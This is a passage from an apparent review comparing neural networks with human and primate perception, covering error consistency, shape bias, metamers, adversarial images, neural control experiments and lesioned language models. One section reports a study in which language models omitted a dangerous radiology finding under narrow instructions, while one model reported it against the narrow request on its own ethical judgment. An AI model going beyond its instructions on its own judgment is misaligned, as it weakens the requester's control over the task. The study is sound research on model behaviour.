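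log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. This depends on the events and not on whether the network sees or reads about them. Real captions leave things out, of course, and it's hard to photograph a belief in free speech. In line with the theory, more detailed captions improved the match between vision and language models.

Huh and colleagues measured convergence by checking whether two models place the same items close together. Among 78 vision models, those that were good at more tasks shared more neighbors with one another. To compare vision with language, the researchers used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model, then counted how many of the matching captions were among the ten nearest to that image's caption in a language model. Better language models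 shared more neighbors with vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten, but that is well above the average of about 0.01 expected from two unrelated layers.

Other researchers have since disputed what is converging. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider layers can look more similar by chance, and that deeper models have more layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for both by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled pairs. The trend toward greater similarity then mostly disappeared from measures of overall geometry such as CKA, but remained in measures of shared neighbors. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score over many layers can remove a trend. They found that larger language models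 still tended to have higher corrected CKA scores when fixed layers were compared, and they consider convergence of overall geometry an open question.

The number of images also affects measured agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased it from 1,024 to a million and found a weaker link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the general drop in agreement on larger sets to the finer distinctions involved. An image's ten nearest neighbors among a million are much more like it than its ten nearest among 1,024. When they increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the number of images, agreement stayed nearly stable.

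*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that relationships among items converge more than exact distances do, even at a global scale. Its global evidence comes from minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect every item. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbors. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among networks that predict how a scene will change, with limits that depend on their architecture.

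Even a complete match in neighbors would not show that two models share a mechanism because, as with RSA, they can represent the same items as similar on the basis of different features. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may cause some of the convergence, since they often try to make AI systems resemble people and tend to use designs that suit the available hardware.

### Does function constrain the material?

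The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes convergent evolution as support for multiple realizability, because unrelated species adapt to similar environments in similar ways, probably by different physical and chemical means. Cao and Yamins instead use convergence to argue for similarity. Both can be right, since two fins, for example, can have the same shape but different chemistry.

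Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a system's function also limits which materials it can be made of. Philosophers' usual examples have a single, clear purpose that many materials could serve, but the brain's functions are messier. Neurons exchange electrical signals, but diffusing gases and non-neuronal cells called astrocytes also affect how they communicate, and the brain's metabolism is closely linked to how it processes information. Pylyshyn imagined replacing brain cells one at a time with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. If those inputs and outputs include all these chemical effects, at the right speed, far fewer materials could reproduce them.

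Cao applies this argument to the full range of brain functions that make up mental life. For a very specific capacity tested under restrictive conditions, Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about the possibility that something quite different could do the same job. Cao gives task-optimized networks as relatively successful examples. Detecting a tone in noise is one such specific capacity.

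## Do models that match human behavior fail as humans do?

If a hard task forced people and networks into the same solution, they should also make the same mistakes. That could mean that a model errs as often as people do, on the same items, or for the same reason. The first can easily be true without the second, and the second without the third. Two students can both score 75 percent on an exam and miss different questions. They can also both miss question 12, one because she misread it and the other because he never learned the material.

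### Errors on the same items

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to test whether two systems err on the same items. Both systems classify the same images, and the experimenter records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two accurate systems will agree on most images by luck, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be about

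E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If they actually agree on a share O of the images, their error consistency is

κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

A κ of 0 means that the model and the human agree no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

In one experiment with black silhouettes of objects, people averaged 75 percent correct and networks 54 percent. For one person and one network with those scores, the agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52. If they agree on 64 percent of the silhouettes, κ = (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. Because their accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1 for this pair. Its maximum is 0.56, which occurs when the person gets every silhouette right that the network does and they agree on 79 percent.

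The most striking results came from pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, people had an average κ of 0.331 with one another. The κ with people was only 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.080 for AlexNet, from 2012. It was 0.066 for CORnet-S, a recurrent network that had the leading Brain-Score and that its developers had called the best current model of the ventral stream. CORnet-S made mistakes much more like those of ResNet-50, with which it had a κ of 0.711.

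Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They aren't sufficient because weakly equivalent systems make all the same errors even when their strategies differ. The claim that they are necessary needs qualifying, because random slips won't coincide even in two people who see in exactly the same way. The consistency between people is therefore a fairer target than a perfect score of 1. Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer a system gives, so calling a dog a cat counts the same as calling it an oven.

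### Where the scores stand

For years, researchers published error consistency scores (κ) without error bars. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) calculated them by repeatedly resampling the trials and recomputing κ. Even with 400 trials, the 95 percent interval for a single pair of classifiers is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalyzed existing benchmarks, the gap between people and networks held up, but many reported differences between networks did not.

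More recent scores come from a benchmark called model-vs-human, in which people see distorted images for a fifth of a second and sort them into 16 categories. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report these results:

| System | Accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 72% | 0.96 | 0.43 |
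| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 73% | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 72% | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 78% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 0.87 | 0.26 |

Imagen is an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures. Some of them had suggested that it makes human-like errors because it learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues suspected that the cause was instead the loss of fine detail when Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. When they blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, its error consistency with humans rose from 0.28 to 0.37 without any retraining.

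The blur seems to work because, in a fifth of a second, human vision is much less sensitive to fine patterns than to coarse ones. Since the researchers chose the blur width that scored best, it's reassuring that a filter based on 1979 measurements of human contrast sensitivity scored almost the same, 0.365. The learned filter's 0.38 is less impressive because that filter was optimized on the benchmark's own images and human answers.

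Part of the old gap between networks and people arose because the networks were given sharper images than people saw. A gap remains, though, and *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark with newer distortions, also reports values of only 0.15 to 0.45.

Greater accuracy won't close the gap. If one system is always right, its error consistency (κ) with any other system is 0, however either one works. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest κ any model could achieve on their benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 percent, and that this limit falls toward 0 as accuracy approaches 100 percent. Models already outperform people on some distortions, and a low κ there may mean only that the model has stopped failing.

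### Shape and texture

The best-known explanation for networks' unhuman mistakes is texture bias. In 2019 Geirhos and other colleagues showed people and networks pictures such as an airplane covered in elephant skin. People nearly always said airplane, while networks trained on ImageNet often said elephant. The standard measure is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Adults score about 0.96, and ordinary networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4.

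Networks can now match people on shape bias. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained a ResNet-50 on images whose sharpness, contrast and color improved during training, much as a child's vision does. Its shape bias reached 0.90, compared with 0.34 after ordinary training on the same photographs. Blur alone raised it only to 0.41 in a separate comparison, while gradually improving contrast sensitivity alone raised it to 0.73.

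A human-like shape bias does not imply human-like errors on individual images. Imagen's shape bias of 0.99 is slightly above the human average, yet its error consistency with humans is only 0.31. Shape bias can also mislead because it is a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that identifies 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures gets the same score, 0.8, as one that identifies 80 percent and 20 percent. They also found that many of the standard test pictures are hard to recognize. When networks could output any ImageNet category, they identified the shape 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent.

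Researchers even disagree about whether these networks depend on texture in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting shape against texture. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but 28 percent when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76 percent of theirs on the shuffled images. The researchers concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape.

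However, shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by estimating how much each distortion reduces the differences between categories. They also warped images instead of shuffling them. At equal estimated damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy to blurring than to warping, which suggests that texture matters more than shape after all. Their estimate of damage depends on a particular set of hand-designed image features, so the result probably won't settle the question.

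The dispute matters less than it might seem for comparing networks with people, because everyone agrees that standard networks and people respond differently to conflicting cues. The shuffled images show another large difference. The cause remains uncertain, and a label like "texture bias" can make it sound more settled than it is.

### Sounds that a model cannot tell apart

All these tests start from a difference that someone already suspected. Another approach uses the model to generate the test. If a model correctly captures what the brain ignores, two stimuli that produce the same response in the model should also produce the same response in the brain.

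Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, applied this idea to a standard hand-built model of the auditory cortex. The model first splits a sound into frequencies, as the cochlea does. A second set of filters then measures how quickly the energy rises and falls over time and how it varies across frequencies. The researchers made a partner for each of 36 natural sounds:

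1. Run the natural sound through the model and record how often each filter's output takes each value.
2. Start with noise and run it through the same model.
3. Adjust the noise repeatedly until every filter produces the same distribution of values as it did for the natural sound.

The two sounds then produce the same average response in every filter, but their events can occur in a different order. A matched version of speech has the original's mixture of rhythms and frequencies but no recognizable speech sounds, and matched music loses its melody.

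Twelve people listened to both versions of the sounds in an fMRI scanner. In primary auditory cortex, the responses to the two versions were nearly the same. The difference was scored on a scale where 0 means identical responses and 1 means that responses to the two versions of a sound were no more alike than responses to unrelated sounds. One voxel in primary cortex scored 0.10, about the same as the 0.09 difference between two measurements of the same sounds. A voxel outside primary cortex scored 0.73, although its repeated measurements differed by only 0.08. Some voxels farther away scored close to 1.

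The usual method, fitting weights to predict responses to natural sounds from the same filters, would have largely missed this, because its predictions were fairly good even outside primary cortex. Natural speech has a characteristic rhythm as well as words, so a model that detects only the rhythm can predict the activity of brain tissue that responds to words. Matched sounds keep the rhythm and remove the words. Fitted weights also cannot make the model predict different average responses to two matched sounds, because every filter has the same average output for both, so any weighted sum of those averages is the same too.

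### Model metamers

Metamers, different stimuli that a system treats as the same, can test trained networks in a similar way. A model that computes only an image's average brightness would have an enormous number of metamers, such as a photograph of a cat and a gray square with the same average brightness. Every useful visual system must also ignore some differences, such as the angle of the light, and metamers show whether a model ignores the same differences as people.

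Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for trained networks. They recorded a network's activity at one stage for a natural image. They then kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it evoked nearly the same activity at that stage. Later stages receive their input from this one, so they also responded similarly to both images, and the network gave both the same label.

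People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognize those made from a network's early stages, but their accuracy fell toward chance for those made from late stages. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, even though the network classified them as reliably as the original photographs. This happened with ten standard networks, including several near the top of a benchmark for predicting neural responses. It also happened with two speech-recognition networks, although auditory networks of this general kind do well on many human hearing tests.

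A set of photographs is very unlikely to expose this failure. It contains no image that people see as static and the network classifies as a cat, so both can label nearly every item correctly. A claim of behavioral equivalence can reasonably be limited to the images people encounter, since no one needs to recognize static. That limit does little to defend a claim of mechanistic equivalence, because a model that worked as the visual system does should discard the same information from any image.

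Making the networks less dependent on texture did not make their metamers more recognizable to people. Training the networks to resist adversarial images helped, but late-stage metamers were still harder to recognize than natural images. How well people recognized a network's metamers was closely related to how well other networks did. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that its task doesn't require it to ignore.

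If so, a stimulus that several networks treat as equivalent to a photograph should look more like the photograph. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated such stimuli, called metamers, for groups of networks by switching between the networks every few steps. Groups of convolutional networks produced much more recognizable late-stage metamers than single networks did, but groups of ordinary vision transformers didn't. The researchers judged recognizability with other networks and measures of image quality, so the result still needs testing on people.

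### Adversarial images

Metamers expose large changes that a network ignores. Adversarial images exploit the opposite fault, in which a network responds to tiny changes it should ignore. Someone who can calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer can change many pixels slightly, each in the direction that favors a wrong label. The network may then label an elephant a clock, while a person still sees an elephant, perhaps with a little grain. The two faults are partly independent. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial changes equally well, and people recognized the metamers of one much better than those of the other.

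Adversarial images can influence people too, although they look like the clearest example of a failure that people don't share with networks. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that when people had to choose between two altered images, changes designed to push a network toward a label also biased their choices toward it. This bias was slight, whereas a network may confidently call an elephant a clock. People and networks apparently share some sensitivity to these changes, but the networks' decisions depend on it far more.

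Researchers also disagree about adversarial images that are not altered photographs, such as patterns of static that a network labels as an object. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often pick out the label a machine had given to static, collages, digits and other images, and took this as evidence that people and machines associate some of the same features with a label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses. If an image is mostly orange and only one of the available labels names something orange, a person can guess that label without seeing the object. When the researchers controlled the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to near chance.

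The second group makes the more convincing case, that people don't share the networks' failure. Someone who can predict how a network will label a pattern of static hasn't been fooled by it, just as a teacher who can predict a pupil's wrong answer doesn't make the same mistake.

### The argument from psychological experiments

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) makes the broadest case against such models, arguing that they account for almost no findings from psychological research. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score mostly use images in which many features vary together, so a network can score well by relying on different features than people do. A controlled experiment instead changes one feature at a time to test a hypothesis about which features people use.

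The uncrowding effect is a good example. People have to say which way two short vertical lines are offset. A square around the lines makes this harder, but adding more squares on either side makes it easier again, apparently because people see the squares as a separate group. In standard feedforward networks, the extra squares only add interference.

The journal published many replies. Golan and colleagues (2023) argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network doesn't refute the rest. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) complained that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model, and proposed adding more human data to shared benchmarks. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) thought that both the enthusiasm and the pessimism were excessive, because networks change quickly and new ones often succeed where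 earlier ones failed.

The progress on shape bias supports that last reply. But Bowers and colleagues were right that controlled experiments are needed. If neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, then each network also needs its own evidence, and the success of one is little evidence for another.

Researchers have since built test suites in response to this challenge. *MindSet: Vision* (2024), from a group that includes Bowers, provides images for testing networks on 30 psychological findings. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested current vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on seven conflicts between cues. Some images combined the coarse pattern of one object with the fine detail of another, and others had the name of one object printed over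 a picture of a different object. The researchers also showed the same images to a very large online sample of people.

| Answer chosen | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pattern, not fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Printed word, not pictured object | 32.5% | 6.6% | 43.3% | 12.0% |
| Left object, not right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
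| Foreground, not background | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |

All the models matched the direction of only three human preferences, including the one for the foreground. On the others, the models differed from one another, sometimes within the same family. So agreement with people on one controlled test is a poor guide to agreement on another. The models' preferences also depended on their instructions. When asked about the printed word, all four models examined in detail chose it more than 98 percent of the time.

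### Missing what is in plain sight

Instructions to look for one thing can also make people miss another, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In one experiment, people counting basketball passes in a video often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. In a later version, 83 percent of radiologists looking for nodules in a chest scan failed to report a gorilla the experimenters had inserted.

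Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found something similar in AI models. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a lung nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the second finding.

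An experiment with images came closer to the original. Shin added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always mentioned it when asked to describe everything in the image.

The behavior is clearly similar, and in both cases a narrow task brings it on. The explanation for people is that counting uses up their limited attention. If the same were true of models, giving them more to do should have made them report the dangerous finding less often. Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule from one to three. With one question, the models almost never reported the finding. With three, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported it 88 percent of the time, while the OpenAI models still never reported it. Answers averaged only 189 characters with one question and were much longer with three. Shin concludes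 that the task narrows what the models include in their answers, and that the mechanism is probably different from the human one.

The behavior of Claude Opus 4.8 supports this interpretation. It reported the dangerous finding in at least 83 percent of cases despite narrow instructions. In one answer it wrote that it couldn't ethically ignore the finding, even though the request concerned only the nodule. This was a decision about what to mention, which a radiologist who never noticed the gorilla could not make.

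Shin argues that following instructions isn't a rival explanation, because instructions also cause the human effect. But a person told to report only the nodule might notice the collapsed lung and leave it out, which would be obedience rather than blindness. Experimenters can check by asking people afterward whether they noticed anything unusual, and many are astonished to learn what they missed. Shin's test compares separate runs with narrow and open instructions, so it shows that a model can report the finding but not whether the model detected it during the narrow task. The study also used language models to judge the answers, and its 12 source images included two duplicates and two that weren't X-rays. These flaws affect the exact rates more than the overall pattern, which was large and appeared in models from several companies.

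The remedy for missed findings depends on their cause. Giving a distracted radiologist fewer things to do at once might help, but narrower requests made the models omit more. A second model that reviewed the same case with open instructions recovered every omitted finding in 24 cases, but it also raised false alerts in 12 percent of cases with nothing to find.

### When can we predict a human failure in a model?

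One basis for prediction is a record of shared errors. Klein and colleagues proved that when two systems have equal accuracy, κ equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the observed agreement. OpenCLIP with blurred images and the average person are both right 72 percent of the time, and their error consistency is 0.37. If a person gets an image wrong, the chance that the model does too is therefore roughly

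0.37 + 0.63 × 0.28 = 0.55

Without knowing that the person had made a mistake, we would have put the probability of an error at 0.28. For a second person, with a κ of 0.43, the same calculation gives 0.59. These figures are approximate because they average over many kinds of distortion, but they suggest that this model predicts a person's mistakes almost as well as another person does.

That prediction holds only for images like the ones in the benchmark, viewed just as briefly. Extending it to a new kind of failure requires some idea of why people fail. If they fail because their eyes lose fine detail, a model that receives equally blurred images lacks the same information and will probably struggle with many of the same items. If they fail because of what they learned from everyday sights or sounds, a model trained on similar material may fail too, as the pitch networks did with transposed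 tones. If they fail because their attention is limited or they get tired, a match on other tests gives little reason to expect the same failure in a model without those limits.

The best check is to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure changes in the same way in people and in the model. Longer viewing should reduce people's errors on briefly shown images, and sharper input should help the model on those same images. Varying the number of questions in Shin's study was a test of this kind, and the result counted against a shared cause. Even without such a test, a human failure is a good reason to examine a model for the same fault. But a model that passes may still have faults that no person has, and checking only for human failures won't reveal them.

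## What can interventions show that matching cannot?

No input can distinguish the two programs in Flanagan's example, but someone who could inspect and change the values inside the computer could easily tell them apart. When the input is 6, only one of the programs ever holds a 12, and changing that 12 to 14 makes it return 128 instead of 126.

Researchers can change corresponding parts of a brain and a network and compare the effects. This tests whether a part has a causal role, which correlated activity alone can't show. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives a medical example. The drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine, but it can also cause headaches. A headache might therefore help predict that a patient will improve, but treating it with Tylenol shouldn't affect the Parkinson's symptoms. Similarly, a group of network units may predict a brain area's activity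 very well but contribute nothing to the network's output.

Sexton and Love (2022) addressed this problem by putting brain activity into a network. As Grujičić and Illari describe the study, they used a linear mapping to translate recorded activity into the format of one layer, replaced that layer's own activity with it, and let the rest of the network name the object. The network could still name it, so the recordings must have contained information that the network's later stages use. But activity from every area of the ventral stream, even the earliest, worked best when substituted into late layers, whereas most comparisons match early areas with early layers. Sexton and Love suggest that higher areas send information about an object's category back to lower ones. Their test doesn't show whether the brain relies on that information in its early areas, because it measured only the network's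 decisions.

### Controlling neurons with images

The least invasive way to change activity inside a brain is to change what the animal sees. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network to design images that would control neural activity in monkeys. They fitted a linear mapping from the network's units to recording sites in V4, then adjusted an image's pixels to change the predicted response. They aimed either to drive a site beyond its highest response to natural images or to activate one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The images largely had the intended effects, even though they were quite unlike the natural images normally used to test such predictions.

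Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended the method to IT in three monkeys. On the first day they recorded from about ten sites. Overnight they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to make subtle changes to a new set of photographs. The next day they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs. In one experiment they tried to raise the activity of a single site without affecting six others. Across 50 ordinary photographs, one target site produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second. It averaged 514 for the altered versions, while the other sites typically changed little.

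They also tried to produce arbitrary patterns of activity across all the sites. The typical shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal activity, about two and a half times the size of the unintended changes. The network had predicted larger and more precise effects, but it mostly predicted correctly which patterns would be easier to produce, a prediction that could easily have failed.

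Grujičić and Illari accept that this kind of experiment improves prediction and control, but they deny that it explains object recognition. Bashivan and colleagues traced the route from the image to V4, but not from V4 to the animal's decision. They also drove neurons above their normal levels, where they may not play their usual role. The researchers were less concerned about explanation, and one of them told MIT News that the model was already useful "whether you understand how the model works or not". The method also can't isolate the contribution of any one part, because an image changes activity at every stage from the retina onward.

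### Changing what people see

Other experiments do measure the effect on a decision. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks to alter photographs of animals, limiting the total change to the equivalent of altering every pixel value by roughly 8 percent of its range. They then showed each photograph to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories.

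Image changes designed using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those designed using a network trained to resist adversarial images could make about 90 percent of people's answers differ from the original category. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular new category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Disrupting people's answers as much as the network's still required changes about twice as large.

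This effect is much larger than the slight bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found, and it suggests that the adversarially trained network relies on many features that people also use. But successful control doesn't require closely matching internals. When Qian and colleagues compared decisions, networks of this general kind resembled monkeys no more than ordinary networks did.

In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted 14 networks to fMRI responses from areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes. The networks predicted new responses about equally well. The researchers then searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter a network's prediction as much as possible. Changes too small for people to notice could move the predicted response of the face area far outside its expected range, though shuffled versions of the same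 changes had little effect. Changes that worked on one standard network often failed on another, so the networks depended on different image details despite their similar accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Adversarially trained networks were more stable, and the image changes designed with them affected other networks more consistently. McNeal and Ratan Murty take this as a sign that these networks are better models of the brain. But they used existing recordings, so nobody has shown the altered images to people in a scanner and measured how the face area responds. The brain may also be less stable than they assume. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo cite an earlier study in which monkey neurons were unexpectedly sensitive to some very small image changes.

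### Stimulating and silencing IT

Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo (2018) intervened on the brain directly rather than through the eyes. In *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex*, they silenced small regions of monkeys' IT, which selectively impaired recognition. They proposed the pattern of deficits as a new test for models.

Most networks can't be tested this way because their units have no positions, so nothing in them corresponds to a small patch of cortex. Topographic networks solve this by giving each unit a position on a flat sheet. They are trained both to perform a task and to make nearby units respond similarly. Patches of units that respond most strongly to faces appear in the later layers, much like the face patches in IT.

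In *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions*, Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024) combined a topographic network with simulations of three interventions: electrical stimulation, silencing with light, and silencing with the drug muscimol. They set the strength and spread of each from neural recordings, without using any behavioral results. They tested the network on five findings from earlier experiments, such as how silencing part of IT affects a monkey's ability to judge the sex of a face. The network reproduced the main qualitative result in all five cases, but in only one when its units were in random positions.

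This is good evidence that the clustering of similar neurons matters for these effects, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the network. Matching five qualitative results is not a demanding test, and any network whose face units are clustered and contribute to its judgments about faces could probably match several of them.

Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, made the test quantitative and used the network to plan new experiments. They simulated the current by adding activity to each unit:

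added activity = min(30 + γf, 200) × e^(−d/λ)

Here f is the number of pulses per second, γ converts it into spikes per second, and d is the unit's distance from the electrode. The constant λ is larger for stronger currents. If the current adds the maximum of 200 spikes per second at the electrode, it adds about 74 at a distance of λ and 27 at twice that distance.

The researchers showed monkeys and networks 4,000 computer-generated images, then placed a virtual grid of electrodes where the network's responses best matched those from the real grid. They used the network to choose the electrodes and image sequences for which stimulation should have the largest effect. Each sequence had seven images that changed gradually. A monkey saw one image from a sequence and had to indicate whether the image looked more like the first or the last in that sequence. The electrode delivered current on a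 random half of the trials.

In the first experiment, the predicted and actual effects had correlations of 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, but stimulation didn't reliably shift the monkeys' choices in the intended direction overall. A second experiment, with nine sites in one monkey, produced a significant shift (p = 0.043) but no significant correlation (0.09 in the 2025 version of the paper). With so few sites, that correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so it neither confirms nor refutes the first result. The implants' signals were deteriorating, and the researchers have since removed the implants. They also never compared the sites and images the network chose with randomly chosen ones.

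A control network, identical except that it lacked the spatial training, predicted one monkey's IT responses about as well as the topographic network did. The linear mapping therefore gave no reason to prefer either network, but only the topographic one could predict the effect of applying current at a particular spot.

### Lesions in networks and patients

Brain damage can serve as an unplanned intervention. *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) describes a study of people with damage to the perirhinal cortex, a region that receives information from the ventral stream. A network that resembles the ventral stream predicted how well these patients could tell objects apart, but not how well people with an intact perirhinal cortex could. The network probably lacks whatever the perirhinal cortex contributes, and this gap would have been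 hard to locate by comparing the network only with healthy people.

More often, researchers damage the network as well. Recent studies do this with language models because clinicians have detailed descriptions of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is typically halting and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense.

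*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for lesions that produce such speech. The researchers asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They disabled attention heads one after another until a classifier, trained mostly on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, labeled the answer as the type of aphasia they wanted. They then restored any heads they hadn't needed to disable. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, and human experts agreed with the classifier on about 90 percent of the lesioned models' answers.

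These numbers show that suitable lesions exist, but the search was designed to find them. Roberts and Pashler's objection to flexible models applies here, since a model with hundreds of heads has an enormous number of possible lesions. Searches guided by statistics of the patients' transcripts instead of the classifier succeeded in at most 10 of the 42 cases. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) has a similar weakness because it ranks units by their link to a type of aphasia before silencing the top ones or overwriting them with random weights.

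Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged models systematically instead of searching for a match. In five models with about a billion parameters each, they set a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. They used another language model to check the resulting 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, and compared them with 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia. Every symptom appeared, and some lesions resembled certain types of aphasia more than others, but the number and mixture of symptoms differed greatly from those of patients.

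Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia probably reflects how the human brain is organized, rather than what happens to any damaged language system. Their study is the better test of similarity because they didn't choose lesions that made the model resemble patients. The two findings are compatible, since a few lesions can produce speech like patients' even if most don't. To make a stronger case for a shared mechanism, researchers would start with a patient's damaged region, identify the corresponding part of the model by an independent method, and predict the patient's deficits from damage to that part.

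Even matching deficits can mislead about how the brain is organized. If one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another shows the reverse, the brain need not have a separate module for each ability. Roll and colleagues cite 1993 work by Plaut and Shallice in which different amounts of damage to a network without separate modules produced this kind of pattern.

### Swapping internal states

Deleting a part shows that it matters, but not what information it carries. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, can test what a part carries by moving an internal state from one run into another, as He and colleagues did with attention heads. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone thinks that it adds the first two, holds their sum in a particular group of units, and then adds the third.

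To test this, run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and save the activity of those units. Then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the units' activity with the saved values. The result depends on what the units do:

| Role of the units | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| They hold the sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| They hold only the first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The network doesn't use their activity | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

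In the last case, the units' activity might still correlate perfectly with the sum of the first two numbers. A linear mapping would find the sum in those units, and only the swap would show that this activity doesn't affect the output.

If the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but correctly describes the effects of changing the states it includes. In practice, researchers test many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the prediction.

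Lindsay describes an experiment of this type on a recurrent network that recognizes objects. Researchers tested whether information about an object's location helps the network recognize it. They replaced the feedback that an image normally produces with feedback from an image with the object somewhere else. If the network uses that information, accuracy should fall more than after a control swap. The researchers concluded that the information was crucial.

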